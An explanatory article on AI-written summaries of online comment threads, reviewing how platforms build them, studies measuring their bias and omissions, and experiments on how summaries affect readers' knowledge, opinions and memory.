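# Do AI summaries of online discussions shape readers' opinions, and how can the influence be measured?

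## What is an AI summary of a discussion, and what could it change in a reader?

An AI summary of an online discussion is a short account, written by software and shown to later readers on a website, of what people have posted in a comment section or forum. It covers a thread, which is a set of comments by several people on one post, article or question. Popular threads run to hundreds or thousands of comments. *Through aggregation to deliberation* (Peters and Ziegele, 2026), an experiment on summaries in comment sections, notes that far more users read comments than write them, and that readers form opinions from what they read.

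Before today's chatbots, summarization software scored each piece of text for importance and copied out the highest-scoring pieces. Large language models, the programs behind the chatbots, write new sentences instead. Platforms have been adding summaries written by these models to discussion pages since about 2024.

YouTube uses an AI summary to sort the comments under some videos into topics. According to YouTube's *Explore comment topics*, an undated help page, the feature covers only large comment sections in the mobile app, and viewers cannot turn it off. Creators get a separate tool. YouTube's *Review & reply to comments* describes it as a summary of how viewers responded, with feedback for future videos. The Washington Post relaunched its comment section as Conversations in December 2024. Its *For Some Readers, Comments Are the Product* (2025), a set of slides for a news-industry event,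 presents the AI summaries there as a "catch-up snapshot". Discourse's *Summarize*, a guide for administrators of Discourse forums, explains how to switch on "gists", very short summaries that appear in the list of threads. Discourse's support forum had active threads about its topic summaries as late as September 2026.

Weibo, one of China's largest social networks, launched summaries of trending hashtags in 2024. Meta has tried summaries of Facebook comments and has extended trending-topic summaries on its Threads app from the United States to Japan, Vietnam, Taiwan and Brazil, as Social Media Today reported. The Weibo and Threads versions condense many separate posts on a subject, so they resemble thread summaries but aren't quite examples of them.

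### How software turns a thread into a summary

All these products involve the same four steps: choosing comments, grouping them, compressing them into text or numbers, and placing the result on a page.

An AI summary can leave out most of a discussion. *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content*, a study of Weibo, collected 2,421 hashtags with summaries and the 22,172 posts that Weibo's software had used as sources. The same hashtags had attracted 644,485 posts in the seven days around their last appearance on the trending list, so the average summary used about nine posts out of roughly 266. Some of the 266 may have appeared after the software wrote the summary, so it may not have had all of them to choose from. In an early test, YouTube's summarizer grouped comments into topics and used only published comments, excluding those held for review and those from blocked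 users, according to PhoneArena's *YouTube starts testing AI summarizer on Shorts (mobile only)*. Creators could also remove individual comments that appeared under a topic, which gave them some control over the input. wpForo, another forum program, has a button that sends every post in the thread to the model, according to its documentation, *AI Topic Summarization*.

Grouping determines which comments count as "the same point". Peters and Ziegele distinguish three criteria: a summary can collect the facts that commenters bring up, the arguments they make, or the opinions they hold. wpForo uses a fixed template with slots for the main question, the key solutions, other important points and, where applicable, whether the thread reached a resolution. This template suits a thread about a broken printer but works rather badly for one about rent control, which has no solution to report. When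 a model turns raw comments directly into prose, there is no separate record of the grouping to inspect.

Compression then shrinks each group to a phrase or a figure, which can shift the meaning slightly even when the thread is tiny. On the forum of Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, hankuoffroad wrote of the site's summary button, "I can't find it on long posts." In the AI summary of that thread, this became hankuoffroad mentioning that the button "is no longer visible on long posts", which turned one person's failure to find the button into a claim about the button itself. The slip was harmless here, but it would matter more in a thread about vaccine side effects. Fidelity is how closely a summary matches its thread in content, balance and tone. Choosing and compressing can each reduce it, and the Weibo study measured a tilt towards positive emotion at both steps.

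Placement determines who sees a summary and when. Meta's Facebook test, as Social Media Today described it, put the summary at the top of some comment streams. Weibo folded its summary below the start of a hashtag page, and users had to click through to a new page to read it in full. According to a thread called *Summarize option* on the forum of Wyze, a maker of home cameras, the feature arrived around 11 February 2025 and sat at the bottom of the discussion, where one regular user had not noticed it. Discourse shows its gists earlier than any of these, in the list of threads, before the reader has opened one. The time of a visit can matter too, because wpForo stores each summary for reuse, and a late visitor may get one that predates the latest replies.

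### One thread, three displays

These steps produce three main forms of output. A narrative summary is a short prose account of what the commenters say. An agreement display shows the number or percentage of commenters who agree or disagree with a position. Opinion clustering sorts participants or comments into groups by similarity and shows readers the groups.

In an invented example, a local paper reports that the council may close Market Street to cars at weekends, and forty people each leave one comment.

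| Comments | Position on the closure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | For | Cafés would gain customers |
| 8 | For | Children would be safer |
| 9 | Against | Shops would lose customers who drive |
| 5 | Against | People who cannot walk far could not reach the pharmacy |
| 5 | For, on one condition | Disabled drivers must keep access |
| 3 | None | Jokes |

A narrative summary might read: "Many commenters welcome the closure, expecting busier cafés and safer streets for children. Others fear for shops that depend on drivers, and some ask how people who cannot walk far would reach the pharmacy." Another might begin: "Fewer than half of commenters back the closure outright, and ten raise the question of access for people with limited mobility." Both are accurate, but a reader would probably get a different impression of the town from each.

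The agreement display looks more objective, but its designer still has to choose which comments to count and how. The 18 comments for the closure are 56% of the 32 that take a plain side, but only 45% of all 40. Leaving out the jokes and counting the five conditional supporters as supporters gives 62%. Whether the display shows a majority depends on that choice, and readers can't tell from a percentage alone which one the designer made.

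Clusters depend on what the software treats as similar. If it sorts the thread by position, it finds 18 people in favour, 14 against and 5 in between. If it sorts by concern, the largest group is 19 people who all write about the revenue of local businesses, ten of them supporters and nine opponents. Another ten people worry about access, and eight about children. Sorting by concern tells a reader who expected two camps something quite different, because it shows that people on opposite sides care about the same thing.

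Some systems cluster people instead of comments, which requires more than a comment section. Polis, a widely used example, asks participants to vote on one another's statements and then groups those who voted alike. In *AI and the future of digital public squares*, Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2026) describe "collective dialogue systems" as one of four ways language models could improve public discussion, but also warn of distinct risks.

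Real displays mix the forms. *Washington Post readers revolt against Bezos's editorial board*, a newsletter hostile to the Post's editorials, reproduces one of the newspaper's comment summaries, which ends by reporting "a strong sentiment in favor of taxing the wealthy". This describes agreement in prose, without a number to check. The Post's slides also show that 353 readers marked one comment "Thoughtful" and 5 marked it "Provocative", the label for a position contrary to the reader's own. At a glance, someone could mistake these counts for agreement, but a reader can find a comment thoughtful and still disagree with all of it.

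### Four things that can change

The operators promise different effects. YouTube presents topics as a way to discover themes and join in, which concerns what a reader knows and does. Nieman Lab's *The Washington Post is launching an AI heavy subscriber only comments system* quotes the Post's launch text, which promised that subscribers would immediately understand "their peers' dominant takeaways and reactions". That promise mainly concerns what a reader believes about other people. Neither company offers to change readers' minds about the issue, though that could still happen.

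A reader's knowledge can be objective, meaning what they can answer correctly on a test about the thread or the issue, or subjective, meaning how well informed they feel. The two often increase together, but Peters and Ziegele describe an "illusion of knowing", in which people mistake text that is easy to process for text they have understood. This seems likely to happen when an easy-to-read summary replaces hundreds of argumentative comments, so a reader who reports feeling better informed has not necessarily learned anything. One kind of knowledge gain is perspective broadening, an increase in the range of positions and reasons that a reader can state fairly, including those they reject.

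Perceived opinion is a reader's estimate of how views are distributed among commenters or among the public. Forty people who chose to comment on Market Street are not a random sample of the town, so a display of their views can make a reader's estimate of opinion in the thread more accurate while making the reader's estimate of opinion in the town less accurate.

The other two are the reader's own opinion on the issue and what the reader writes. Each of the four can change without the others. Suppose a resident mildly favours the closure, guesses that opinion is evenly split, and has not thought about the pharmacy.

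- She reads a narrative summary and can now explain the access objection. She still favours the closure as much as before, still guesses at an even split, and posts the comment she had in mind. Only her knowledge of the arguments has changed.
- She sees "56% in favour" and nothing else. Her guess about opinion goes from 50 to 56. She has learned no reason for either side, and her own view stays put.
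- She has already read the whole thread, and then meets a summary that opens with the pharmacy and gives it most of the space. She learns no new fact about the issue or the other commenters, yet her support weakens.
- She keeps her view and her estimate, but drops her planned sentence about "my mother's knees" and writes about "access for people with limited mobility", a phrase from the summary.

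The third case is a framing effect, a change of opinion that comes from which considerations a text stresses, or how it words them, while the underlying facts stay the same. The fourth looks trivial in one person, but across thousands of readers it could lead to homogenisation, a fall in the variety of opinions or wording. There is some evidence that summaries affect wording. In two preregistered experiments with simulated social media, *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* found that users who had seen summaries wrote comments closer in meaning to them. Similar comments do not establish similar opinions, because people can take a phrase from a summary to argue against it, or pick up its list of topics while keeping their own conclusions.

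The same caution applies to data from live platforms, where researchers can easily collect posts but not beliefs. The Weibo study examined the emotional tone of later posts under a hashtag, which is only one aspect of what people write. A reader could revise their estimate of public opinion, or change sides, without posting.

### Influence compared with what?

Few people read all of a long thread carefully, so careful reading is often a poor baseline for judging a summary. Peters and Ziegele describe "reading overload", in which users facing a vast discussion read selectively and often attend only to a few salient or extreme comments. For many readers, then, the alternative to a summary is skimming the comments at the top.

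Software usually also chooses which comments people see when they skim a thread. Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system* explains that Facebook orders comments by predicting which ones will interest the individual user, based on signals that include a comment's general relevance and popularity and the user's recent activity. Instagram ranks comments higher if the user is less likely to report them for breaking the rules, according to Meta's *Instagram Comments AI system*. Two neighbours who skim the same thread on Facebook may therefore read different comments. Neither has a neutral view of the discussion, even before reading a summary.

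Other readers would have read nothing without the summary. Discourse's gists, for example, reach people who are scanning a list of threads and may open none of them.

The measured effect of a summary depends on what reading it is compared with. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that residents estimate what share of commenters with a clear position favour closing Market Street. The true figure is 56%. Residents who read all forty comments estimate 55% on average, those who skim the top three, all from worried shopkeepers, estimate 30%, and those who read none estimate 50%. A fourth group reads a summary that leads with the objections and estimates 45%. The summary has lowered the estimate by 10 points compared with full reading and by 5 compared with no reading, but raised it by 15 compared with skimming. A critic could report that the summary makes the closure look unpopular, and would be right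 about residents who would otherwise have read all the comments or none. The platform could reply that the summary corrects a false impression of hostility, and would be right about residents who would otherwise have skimmed.

So a claim that a summary "influences" people is incomplete until it says what the summary is being compared with. Comparing it with the whole thread shows what the summary left out or distorted. To predict what happens when a platform adds summaries, the relevant comparison is with the page as people used it before, including any skimming. Comparing two equally accurate summaries, like the two Market Street paragraphs above, isolates summary-driven change, which is the part of an opinion change that would have differed if the reader had seen the other version. A reader who changes sides after learning about the pharmacy, and would have done so with either paragraph,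 has responded to the thread's content rather than to how one summary presented it.

A summary can also change how much of the thread people read. In the preregistered experiments, AI exposure reduced engagement with conversation threads. The Washington Post's slides report that after its relaunch, quality rose and engagement among the existing audience fell, but the paper had introduced prompted questions and new reaction buttons at the same time, so the summaries may not be the cause. If some readers use a summary as a way into the comments and others read it instead of them, two people who saw the same summary may end up with different information, so a study needs to record what each of them read afterwards.

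## How far do summaries depart from the threads they report?

Each step in summarizing a thread can make the summary less faithful to it. The software may sample an unrepresentative set of comments, drop some of their points, word the rest more strongly than the commenters did, or shift the balance between the sides. Researchers have measured each of these problems, but mostly on Weibo posts, European Parliament speeches, survey answers and reviews rather than ordinary comment threads.

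### From 0.39 to 1.04 on Weibo

The Weibo study, *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content*, audited a working product and measured the effects of selecting posts and writing summaries separately. For each of the 2,421 hashtags, the researchers used a sentiment model, a program that rates the emotional tone of a text, to score all the posts, the posts that Weibo's software had sampled, and the summary. Scores usually fall between -2 for very negative and 2 for very positive. All posts averaged 0.39, the sampled posts 0.45 and the summaries 1.04. Sampling therefore accounts for 0.06 of the 0.65 rise, and writing for 0.59, or about nine-tenths.

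The study also reports that sampled posts differed significantly in tone from all posts for 1,939 of the hashtags. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test treats the median score of the sampled posts as exact, although it rests on only about nine posts per hashtag. Nine posts drawn at random would often miss the true median by enough to count as a significant difference. The small shift of 0.06 in the averages is a better guide. The researchers noticed that the software often picked posts from influential users, such as verified institutions and accounts with many followers. That could explain a mild shift in tone, since a city's press office, for example, will usually write more positively about a new bus route than its passengers will.

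The jump of 0.59 in the writing is too large and consistent to be chance, but it may not all be distortion. A sentiment model can score formal summary prose differently from short posts full of slang and emojis. Comparing an average to a single score can also mislead. Suppose six posts score 1.2 and three score -1.2, which gives an average of 0.4. A summary might read "Most users were delighted, though some complained." The model gives that sentence a single score, which need not be 0.4. If the score were 1.0, the summary would look too positive even though it had the balance right.

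Other figures in the study show that the scores aren't just an effect of style. The sample sizes in its later analysis imply that 642 of 2,209 summaries, or 29%, scored as negative, so the model does not rate all formal prose as positive. Posts under the hashtags with negative summaries were also more negative to begin with, by 1.12 points compared with hashtags that had no summary. The summaries therefore broadly followed the direction of the posts' sentiment, but they may have exaggerated its strength. Researchers could test this by having people write neutral summaries of the same sampled posts. If those also scored about 1.04, the rise would come from the genre and not from Weibo's software.

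The authors also point to the Chinese government's long-standing efforts to promote "positive energy" in online discussion, which may influence how a Chinese company trains and deploys such a system. They did not test this explanation. If it is correct, the tilt may not appear on other platforms. There is also some evidence that the direction of the tilt varies. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested thirteen models that are now old and found that most gave too much weight to negative product reviews. All thirteen over-represented left-leaning tweets, while most over-represented right-leaning news articles.

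### Points that go missing

Weibo's software discarded most posts before the summary was written, but a model that receives an entire discussion can still leave people out of its summary. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, tested five models on 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. These debates are more formal than comment threads, but in both, many people take turns addressing one question.

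The researchers needed a new measure for the audit because standard ones hardly penalize a summary that misreports who said what. In their toy example, John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste and Ringo would prefer pastries. On BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, a faithful summary scored 0.79, a version that swapped John's and Paul's opinions scored 0.72, and a legitimate paraphrase scored only 0.62. The researchers therefore had a second model extract what each summary attributed to each speaker, and compared this with what the speaker had originally said. On this measure, the swapped version scored 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.56.

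When the models summarized a debate in one step, they generally represented speakers in the middle worst. Two Claude models favoured early speakers, while two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, favoured late ones and left out many in the middle altogether. GPT-5 showed the weakest effect. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention made no significant difference to this pattern. It helped to summarize each speech separately under fixed headings (issue, position, argument, proposal), combine the results heading by heading, and only then write the final text.

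Reducing the effect of speaking order also revealed a political effect in Phi-4's summaries, which covered parties left of centre more fully. The Claude models' summaries did the same. The gap arose mainly because the summaries omitted more of what the other parties' speakers had said.

The order of comments may matter less in an ordinary thread. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), an audit of 18 models that summarized survey answers on public questions, found no meaningful effect of the order in which the answers appeared. This is compatible with the parliamentary result because the two studies used different measures. The parliamentary measure counts a point only when the summary attributes it to the right speaker, while the audit measured whether a summary captured a person's opinion, which it can do by including someone else's similar answer. Comment summaries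 usually don't name commenters, so leaving out a comment does little harm if ten others made the same point, but more if nobody else did.

*ThreadSumm* (Olabisi, Mitra and Agrawal, 2026) tested three old models on real threads, 250 from Reddit and 117 from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The threads were short, averaging eight to ten posts. One of the measures, QAGS, uses automatically generated questions to check whether a summary agrees with its source. On the Reddit threads, summaries produced by a plain request scored between 33 and 38 out of 100. Scores rose to between 50 and 56 when the model first listed the topics and the separate claims, put the claims in order, and then chose among several drafts. An auditor can also inspect a list of this kind.

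### Does the balance between sides survive?

A summary can mention every side and still misstate how much people disagreed. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) studied this with film reviews in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. About 40% of the films had directly opposing verdicts on at least one aspect, such as the script or pacing. When models had to reconcile the reviews while writing, some strong ones, including GPT-5, represented the disagreement reasonably well, but smaller or differently trained ones did much worse.

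Results were steadier when a separate procedure combined the opinions first and the language model only put the outcome into words. The procedure searches for the description of a film that disagrees least with the reviews taken together. This makes the weighing of opinions visible, but not necessarily neutral. If the procedure simply adds up the disagreements, it picks the majority's view on any yes-or-no matter. *REFER* (2025) instead prompts a model to classify how frequent each opinion is, then uses later prompts to compare the draft with those frequencies and revise it.

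In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how contested a proposal is. They turned two parliamentary debates into graphs in which arguments support or attack a proposal or one another. Every proposal starts with a score of 0.5, which rises towards 1 when support is stronger and falls towards 0 when attacks are stronger.

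Leaving arguments out of a summary can change a proposal's score even if nobody in the debate has changed their mind. The researchers gave each argument a starting strength of 0.2. If all the arguments bear directly on the proposal, *n* supporting arguments have a combined strength of 1 − 0.8ⁿ, and the same formula applies to attacks. The proposal's score is 0.5 plus half the difference between the combined strengths of support and attack. With three arguments on each side, the score is 0.5. If a summary drops two of the attacks, the score rises to 0.64.

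A real proposal to continue a programme of better regulation scored 0.47 in the debate, which means slight net opposition. It scored 0.89 in a summary by Claude Haiku, a smaller model from Anthropic, because the summary kept three supporting arguments and only one attack. The larger Claude Sonnet kept six attacks, and the proposal scored 0.54 in its summary. Across all the proposals, between 19% and 53% stayed on the same side of 0.5 as in the debate, depending on the model and the debate.

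Those percentages probably overstate the distortion. Of the seven proposals whose scores the researchers list for the second debate, four scored 0.50, so even a summary that put one of them at 0.52 could count as a failure. The formula also depends on length. Thirty arguments for a proposal and ten against give 0.55, while six for and two against, the same three-to-one ratio, give 0.69. A short summary that kept the proportions of a long debate would therefore look more one-sided than the debate itself.

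Plain counts of arguments avoid this problem. In the second debate, supporting arguments made up 50% of the total for an average proposal, compared with 52% in Sonnet's summary and 65% in Haiku's. This still suggests that Haiku, the smaller model, overrepresented supporting arguments. But two debates are a small sample, and the software that sorted the arguments matched human labels only 68% of the time in a separate test.

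### Who counts as a minority?

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* provides the most direct evidence on minority views. The researchers collected 1,000 answers from people in the United States on tariff policy and another 1,000 on how AI changes life, and had the models summarize each set. To measure coverage, they asked human judges to write down their own opinions and then rate, among other things, how well a summary represented them. They trained a small model on 3,600 of the 4,500 resulting judgements and kept the other 900 for testing. The trained model scores from 0 to 1 how well a summary represents a given opinion. Its scores correlated moderately with human ratings, at about 0.48, while the best general-purpose model reached only about 0.20.

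The study defined minority views in two ways, and added a randomly chosen group as a control.

| Who counted as a minority | Shortfall in coverage, tariffs | Shortfall in coverage, AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought most Americans disagreed with them | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| People whose answers were unusual in content | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average |
| Randomly chosen people | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

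A shortfall of 0.08 is large for this test. The best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07 on the overall quality score, which averages coverage with three other ratings.

Neither definition identifies the smaller side in a dispute, however, and the two groups barely overlapped. Some people who felt they were in a minority had written ordinary answers, for example that they were unsure about tariffs and wanted more data. One of the unusual answers came from somebody who used AI to help ferment kombucha, a detail that a summary of 1,000 answers can reasonably omit. The audit shows that unusual or hesitant answers get less coverage than others, but another standard is needed to decide which of these omissions are unfair.

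### What Wikipedia editors want from a summary

How serious an omission is depends partly on what the reader wants to do. For *Towards Insider Summarization for Mediation Instead of Moderation*, Cho, Zachry and McDonald (2025) interviewed 14 Wikipedia editors about talk pages, where editors argue over the content of an article. Each editor thought aloud while reading a real dispute, wrote a summary for fellow editors, and then assessed an AI summary of the same dispute. One dispute was about whether French is an official language of Vatican City.

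Based on the interviews, the researchers classed only the editors' arguments as mandatory in a summary. They recommended including the sources cited and their reliability, any broken rules and who broke them, and how the discussion ended. They considered the topic optional. They advised against judgements on the arguments, remarks about editors' behaviour, and opinions on the outcome, which could make the summary less neutral.

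The interviewees disagreed about usernames. One said that who you are matters on Wikipedia, while another worried that readers would focus on a familiar name instead of the point being made. In the Vatican dispute, one participant turned out to be using a "sock puppet", a deceptive second account. Of the five people who read this dispute, two thought less of the argument as a result, two did not much mind, and one was torn. A summary that leaves out the sock puppet is adequate for someone who just wants to know about French in the Vatican, but it lacks something important for an editor deciding whether to reopen the question.

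Many of the interviewees preferred their own "insider" summaries, but some liked the AI's "outsider" version because it went straight to the disagreement. Several complained that the AI summaries did not explain how the dispute had ended or give enough detail on sources and policies. These responses are weak evidence of what models can do, because the researchers deliberately used a minimal prompt that asked the model to identify the dispute and be very concise. Cho and colleagues ask whether there is "really a single right summary", and the responses do suggest that a single fidelity score cannot serve every reader.

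### Three standards of fair coverage

Even readers with the same purpose can disagree about how much space each side deserves. Suppose 40 people comment on a plan to open the town library on Sundays. Of these, 34 are in favour, 4 are against, and 2 propose late opening on Saturdays instead. Half the supporters say that families are free on Sundays, and the other half say that students need somewhere quiet. The opponents each give a different reason. One quotes a clause in the staff contract that rules out Sunday work, and the others mention heating, parking and a day of rest. The two who prefer Saturdays attach a budget.

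Under proportional coverage, each position gets the same share of the summary as it has of the comments. Supporters' views would fill 85% of the text, repeating the same two reasons, and the Saturday proposal would get 5%.

Li and colleagues criticize the proportional standard for this kind of repetition and propose equal coverage instead, which requires that a randomly chosen sentence of the summary be equally likely to cover a comment from any side. A summary with one sentence for each reason would have seven sentences, and every comment would match exactly one of them. Each comment, whichever side it is on, would therefore have a one in seven chance of being covered by a randomly chosen sentence. The summary would fully meet the standard while giving four of its seven sentences to the four opponents.

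A summary that covered arguments according to their quality would give more space to the contract clause and the budget, because those arguments come with evidence. The exact shares depend on who judges the quality, so the last row of the table shows only one possible judgement.

| Standard | In favour | Against | Saturday instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional coverage | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Equal coverage, one sentence per reason | 29% | 57% | 14% |
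| Quality of argument, one possible verdict | 20% | 40% | 40% |

No summary of this thread can meet all three standards, since supporters can't have 85%, 29% and 20% of the same text. The standards conflict because many comments repeat the same points. If all 40 comments had made different points, a summary with one sentence for each would be both proportional and equal. The standards probably differ most in popular threads, where hundreds of people make the same few points. "Equal coverage" could also mean giving each position a third of the space, which would produce another result.

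Li and colleagues tested their preference on 25 summaries of product reviews for which the proportional and equal measures disagreed about fairness. Human raters sided with equal coverage in 17 cases and with proportional coverage in 8. But the raters had first been told to list all the unique opinions in the reviews, which may have encouraged them to count distinct points rather than people. The choice of standard matters in practice because developers can train models to meet it. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) trained three small models towards equal coverage of reviews and tweets. This cut the models' consistent tilt towards particular groups by 62% to 73% without making the summaries noticeably worse. A model trained this way would still fail an audit that used the proportional standard.

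Including a count can ease the conflict. If the library summary opens with "34 of 40 commenters support Sunday opening" and then gives each reason one sentence, readers learn the true shares without the repetition. The designer still has to decide which reason comes first and whether the contract clause deserves more space than the parking.

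## Do readers of summaries understand and remember a discussion better?

The best evidence on whether people learn from thread summaries is the experiment by Peters and Ziegele. People who saw a summary above a comment section answered slightly more factual questions correctly and felt better informed, but most of the gain in correct answers came from one type of summary. Other researchers have tested AI summaries of historical events, a short video and news articles, as well as AI answers to search questions, so their results apply to threads only by analogy.

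### Forty comments on cannabis

Peters and Ziegele ran their experiment in Germany in 2023, with 643 adults in the final sample. Everyone saw the same invented social media post about legalizing cannabis, followed by the same 40 comments, 1,182 words in all. The comments were real ones from Facebook. The researchers had edited some of them lightly, to hide the authors or to add a source or figure. For 332 of the participants, the page had no summary. The other 311 saw one of three kinds above the comments:

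- A fact summary gave six facts, three favouring legalization and three against. One was that alcohol kills 74,000 people a year in Germany and tobacco 127,000, while cannabis directly kills none. Another was that, according to experts, cannabis triples the risk of psychosis.
- An argument summary gave three arguments for legalization and three against, such as the argument that alcohol and tobacco are legal despite being more harmful.
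- An opinion summary gave seven positions ranging from support to opposition, including support for legalization only under strict regulation.

People, not AI, wrote all of these summaries. The experiment therefore shows how a carefully balanced summary can help readers, but an AI summary with the faults described in the previous section might help them less.

Participants had to stay on the page for at least 45 seconds. To measure objective knowledge, the researchers then asked them to mark five statements, such as "Stretched cannabis often contains heroin", as true, false or "I don't know". The comments contained all five answers. Each statement disappeared after 15 seconds so that nobody could look up the answer. Participants also rated how well informed and how overloaded they felt, on scales from 1 to 7.

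On average, having a summary on the page raised objective knowledge by 0.35 on the scale from 0 to 5. It also raised subjective knowledge by 0.30 and lowered overload by 0.21. These effects are statistically significant but small. The gain in objective knowledge amounts to about one extra correct answer for every three people, and whether a person had a summary explains only 2.4% of the variation in test scores.

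The averages include people who overlooked the summary. When the researchers asked whether there had been one, 27% of those who had a summary answered no, and 22% of those without one answered yes. The benefit for people who read the summary may therefore be somewhat larger than 0.35.

Participants with and without a summary reported reading about the same number of comments. Peters and Ziegele conclude that the summaries helped people process the comments more efficiently rather than read fewer of them. That may not hold on a real website, where visitors don't have to stay for 45 seconds and can leave after reading the summary.

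### Most of the gain came from the fact summaries

Splitting the results by type of summary changes the picture considerably.

| Summary on the page | Objective knowledge (0 to 5) | Subjective knowledge (1 to 7) | Overload (1 to 7) | Average time on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.79 | 3.43 | 4.5 minutes |
| Facts | 4.06 | 4.15 | 3.20 | 4.7 minutes |
| Arguments | 3.40 | 4.20 | 3.18 | 3.4 minutes |
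| Opinions | 3.20 | 3.91 | 3.26 | 5.6 minutes |

People with a fact summary scored 0.85 higher than people without a summary, while people with an opinion summary scored no higher. People with an argument summary scored 0.19 higher, but only 95 people in that group completed the test, so a difference of that size could easily be chance. When the groups are weighted by size, the fact summary accounts for about five-sixths of the average gain.

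The likely reason is that the fact summaries displayed some of the test answers. The argument summaries referred to those answers less directly, and readers of the opinion summaries had to find them in the comments, as did people with no summary. The experiment therefore shows that people remember a fact better if the page also states it at the top. This is a real benefit, since summaries are largely meant to draw attention to key points, but it is much narrower than understanding the discussion. If the test had asked about facts that appeared only in the comments, the fact summaries might have made no difference, or even lowered scores by drawing attention away from those facts.

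Peters and Ziegele also note as a limitation that people without a summary had less text to read, so some of the gain could come from seeing information twice rather than from having it condensed. They suggest giving the comparison group extra text, such as randomly selected content.

The score of 3.21 without a summary is also hard to interpret. Someone who guessed true or false for all five statements would get 2.5 right on average, and many Germans had presumably heard some of the facts on the news. No group took the test without reading the comments, so the experiment doesn't show how much people learned from the comments. It measures what a summary adds for people who also have the whole thread, and doesn't compare reading only a summary with reading only the comments or reading nothing.

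The test also measured knowledge of cannabis rather than of the discussion. Someone could get all five answers right and still be unable to explain why any commenter opposed legalization. Readers may have learned reasons from the argument summaries and the range of positions from the opinion summaries, but the test would not have measured either. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on whether summaries broaden readers' perspectives.

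The study also cannot show whether the summaries changed participants' opinions on cannabis, because the researchers asked for those opinions only before participants read the page.

Summaries may also save time. In the table, people with an argument summary spent about a minute less on the page than people without a summary, and scored no worse. Reading the comments alone would take about five minutes at an ordinary speed. But the times varied enormously within each group, and a few people who left the page open while doing something else could have shifted the averages, so this is only weak evidence.

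### Plainer prose may be easier to remember

Readers may also benefit from how a summary is worded. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human accounts of historical events. In the first experiment, 193 people in the United States read roughly 500 words about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, either in a post by experts at the University of Washington or in a text by GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in the spring of 2024. Those who read the AI text answered more of the five factual questions correctly. The difference was 0.48 standard deviations, so the average reader of the AI text did better than about 68% of those who read the experts' post.

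That comparison favoured the AI because the researchers had given ChatGPT the five questions and answers and told it to write an overview that would let readers answer them. The experts had written their post without any test in mind.

A second experiment, with about 1,900 people, was fairer. It covered the same strike and the student protests of the Third World Liberation Front, which began in 1968. The human texts were Wikipedia articles, lightly edited to match the AI texts in length, and the researchers chose questions that readers could answer from any version. The difference was again 0.48. The advantage was similar across levels of income, education and digital literacy, and telling readers that AI had written the text did not reduce it.

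Karell and colleagues could not establish why the AI texts worked better, but they found that these texts had shorter sentences than the Wikipedia articles and scored as easier to read on two standard formulas. Easier prose would explain the result without any special ability to summarize, because both groups read texts of similar length about the same events. A thread is usually far messier than a Wikipedia article, with repetition, jokes and half-finished arguments, so clear prose might help its readers even more. But a thread also contains conflicting claims, and a few questions about a strike don't test whether readers remember who disputes what.

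The second experiment also included AI texts with a deliberate political slant, which the researchers produced by giving the model a set of survey answers typical of a conservative or a liberal before asking for the summary. Readers of both slanted versions scored higher on the factual test than readers of Wikipedia, and readers of the conservative version did slightly better than readers of the AI text with no deliberate slant. People can learn the right dates from a slanted account, so a high score on a factual test is no evidence that a summary is balanced. The researchers warn that the slant could still affect readers' attitudes.

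### False details can replace what people saw

An inaccurate summary can change what people remember of the original. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, showed people a video of a car hitting a pedestrian. The participants later read an accurate or misleading AI summary of the video and took a memory test on what they had seen. After an accurate summary, 84% remembered the key detail correctly, compared with 45% after a misleading one, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). Khusainov's (2026) Russian report on the study adds that the effect was the same whether people believed a human or an AI had written the summary.

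The gap of 39 percentage points is large, but it is between a misleading summary and an accurate one. An accurate summary can refresh people's memory, so the gap between a misleading summary and no summary may be smaller.

The researchers also checked how often AI summaries of such videos go wrong. They asked two consumer AI systems for factual, neutral summaries of two almost identical 25-second clips. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 19 of the 20 summaries left out the main event, the car hitting the pedestrian. This is weak evidence of how often AI leaves out the main point of a thread, because two similar clips are a very small sample and a system that misses something in a video might have no trouble with written comments.

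The two findings together also don't show that AI summaries usually distort memory. The 19 summaries omitted information, whereas the misleading summaries in the memory experiment contained false information. Someone who saw a collision and then reads a summary that doesn't mention it may simply notice the omission. Sim and colleagues think such omissions are likely to matter, but their memory experiment didn't test them.

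Another experiment used text, so it was closer to a thread. Participants read an article, then some read an honest or misleading AI summary of it while others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot. They then took a 15-question recall test. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that slight misinformation in the conversations led to more false memories and fewer correct ones. Deccan Herald's *AI doesn’t just lie it can make you believe it* reports that people who received misleading summaries or chats also remembered less of the true information and were less confident about what they remembered correctly.

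In both experiments, people saw the original before the AI's version. Readers see them in the same order on a forum that puts its summary at the bottom of the thread, as Wyze did. With this order, someone who had read the Fedora post about the missing summary button might later remember the summary's overstated version instead. When the summary is at the top, as in Meta's test on Facebook, a reader who continues to the comments can still correct a false impression, though the summary might also influence how they read the comments. The experiments did not test that order. A reader who stops at the summary has no memory of the thread to distort, but knows only the summary's version, including any mistakes.

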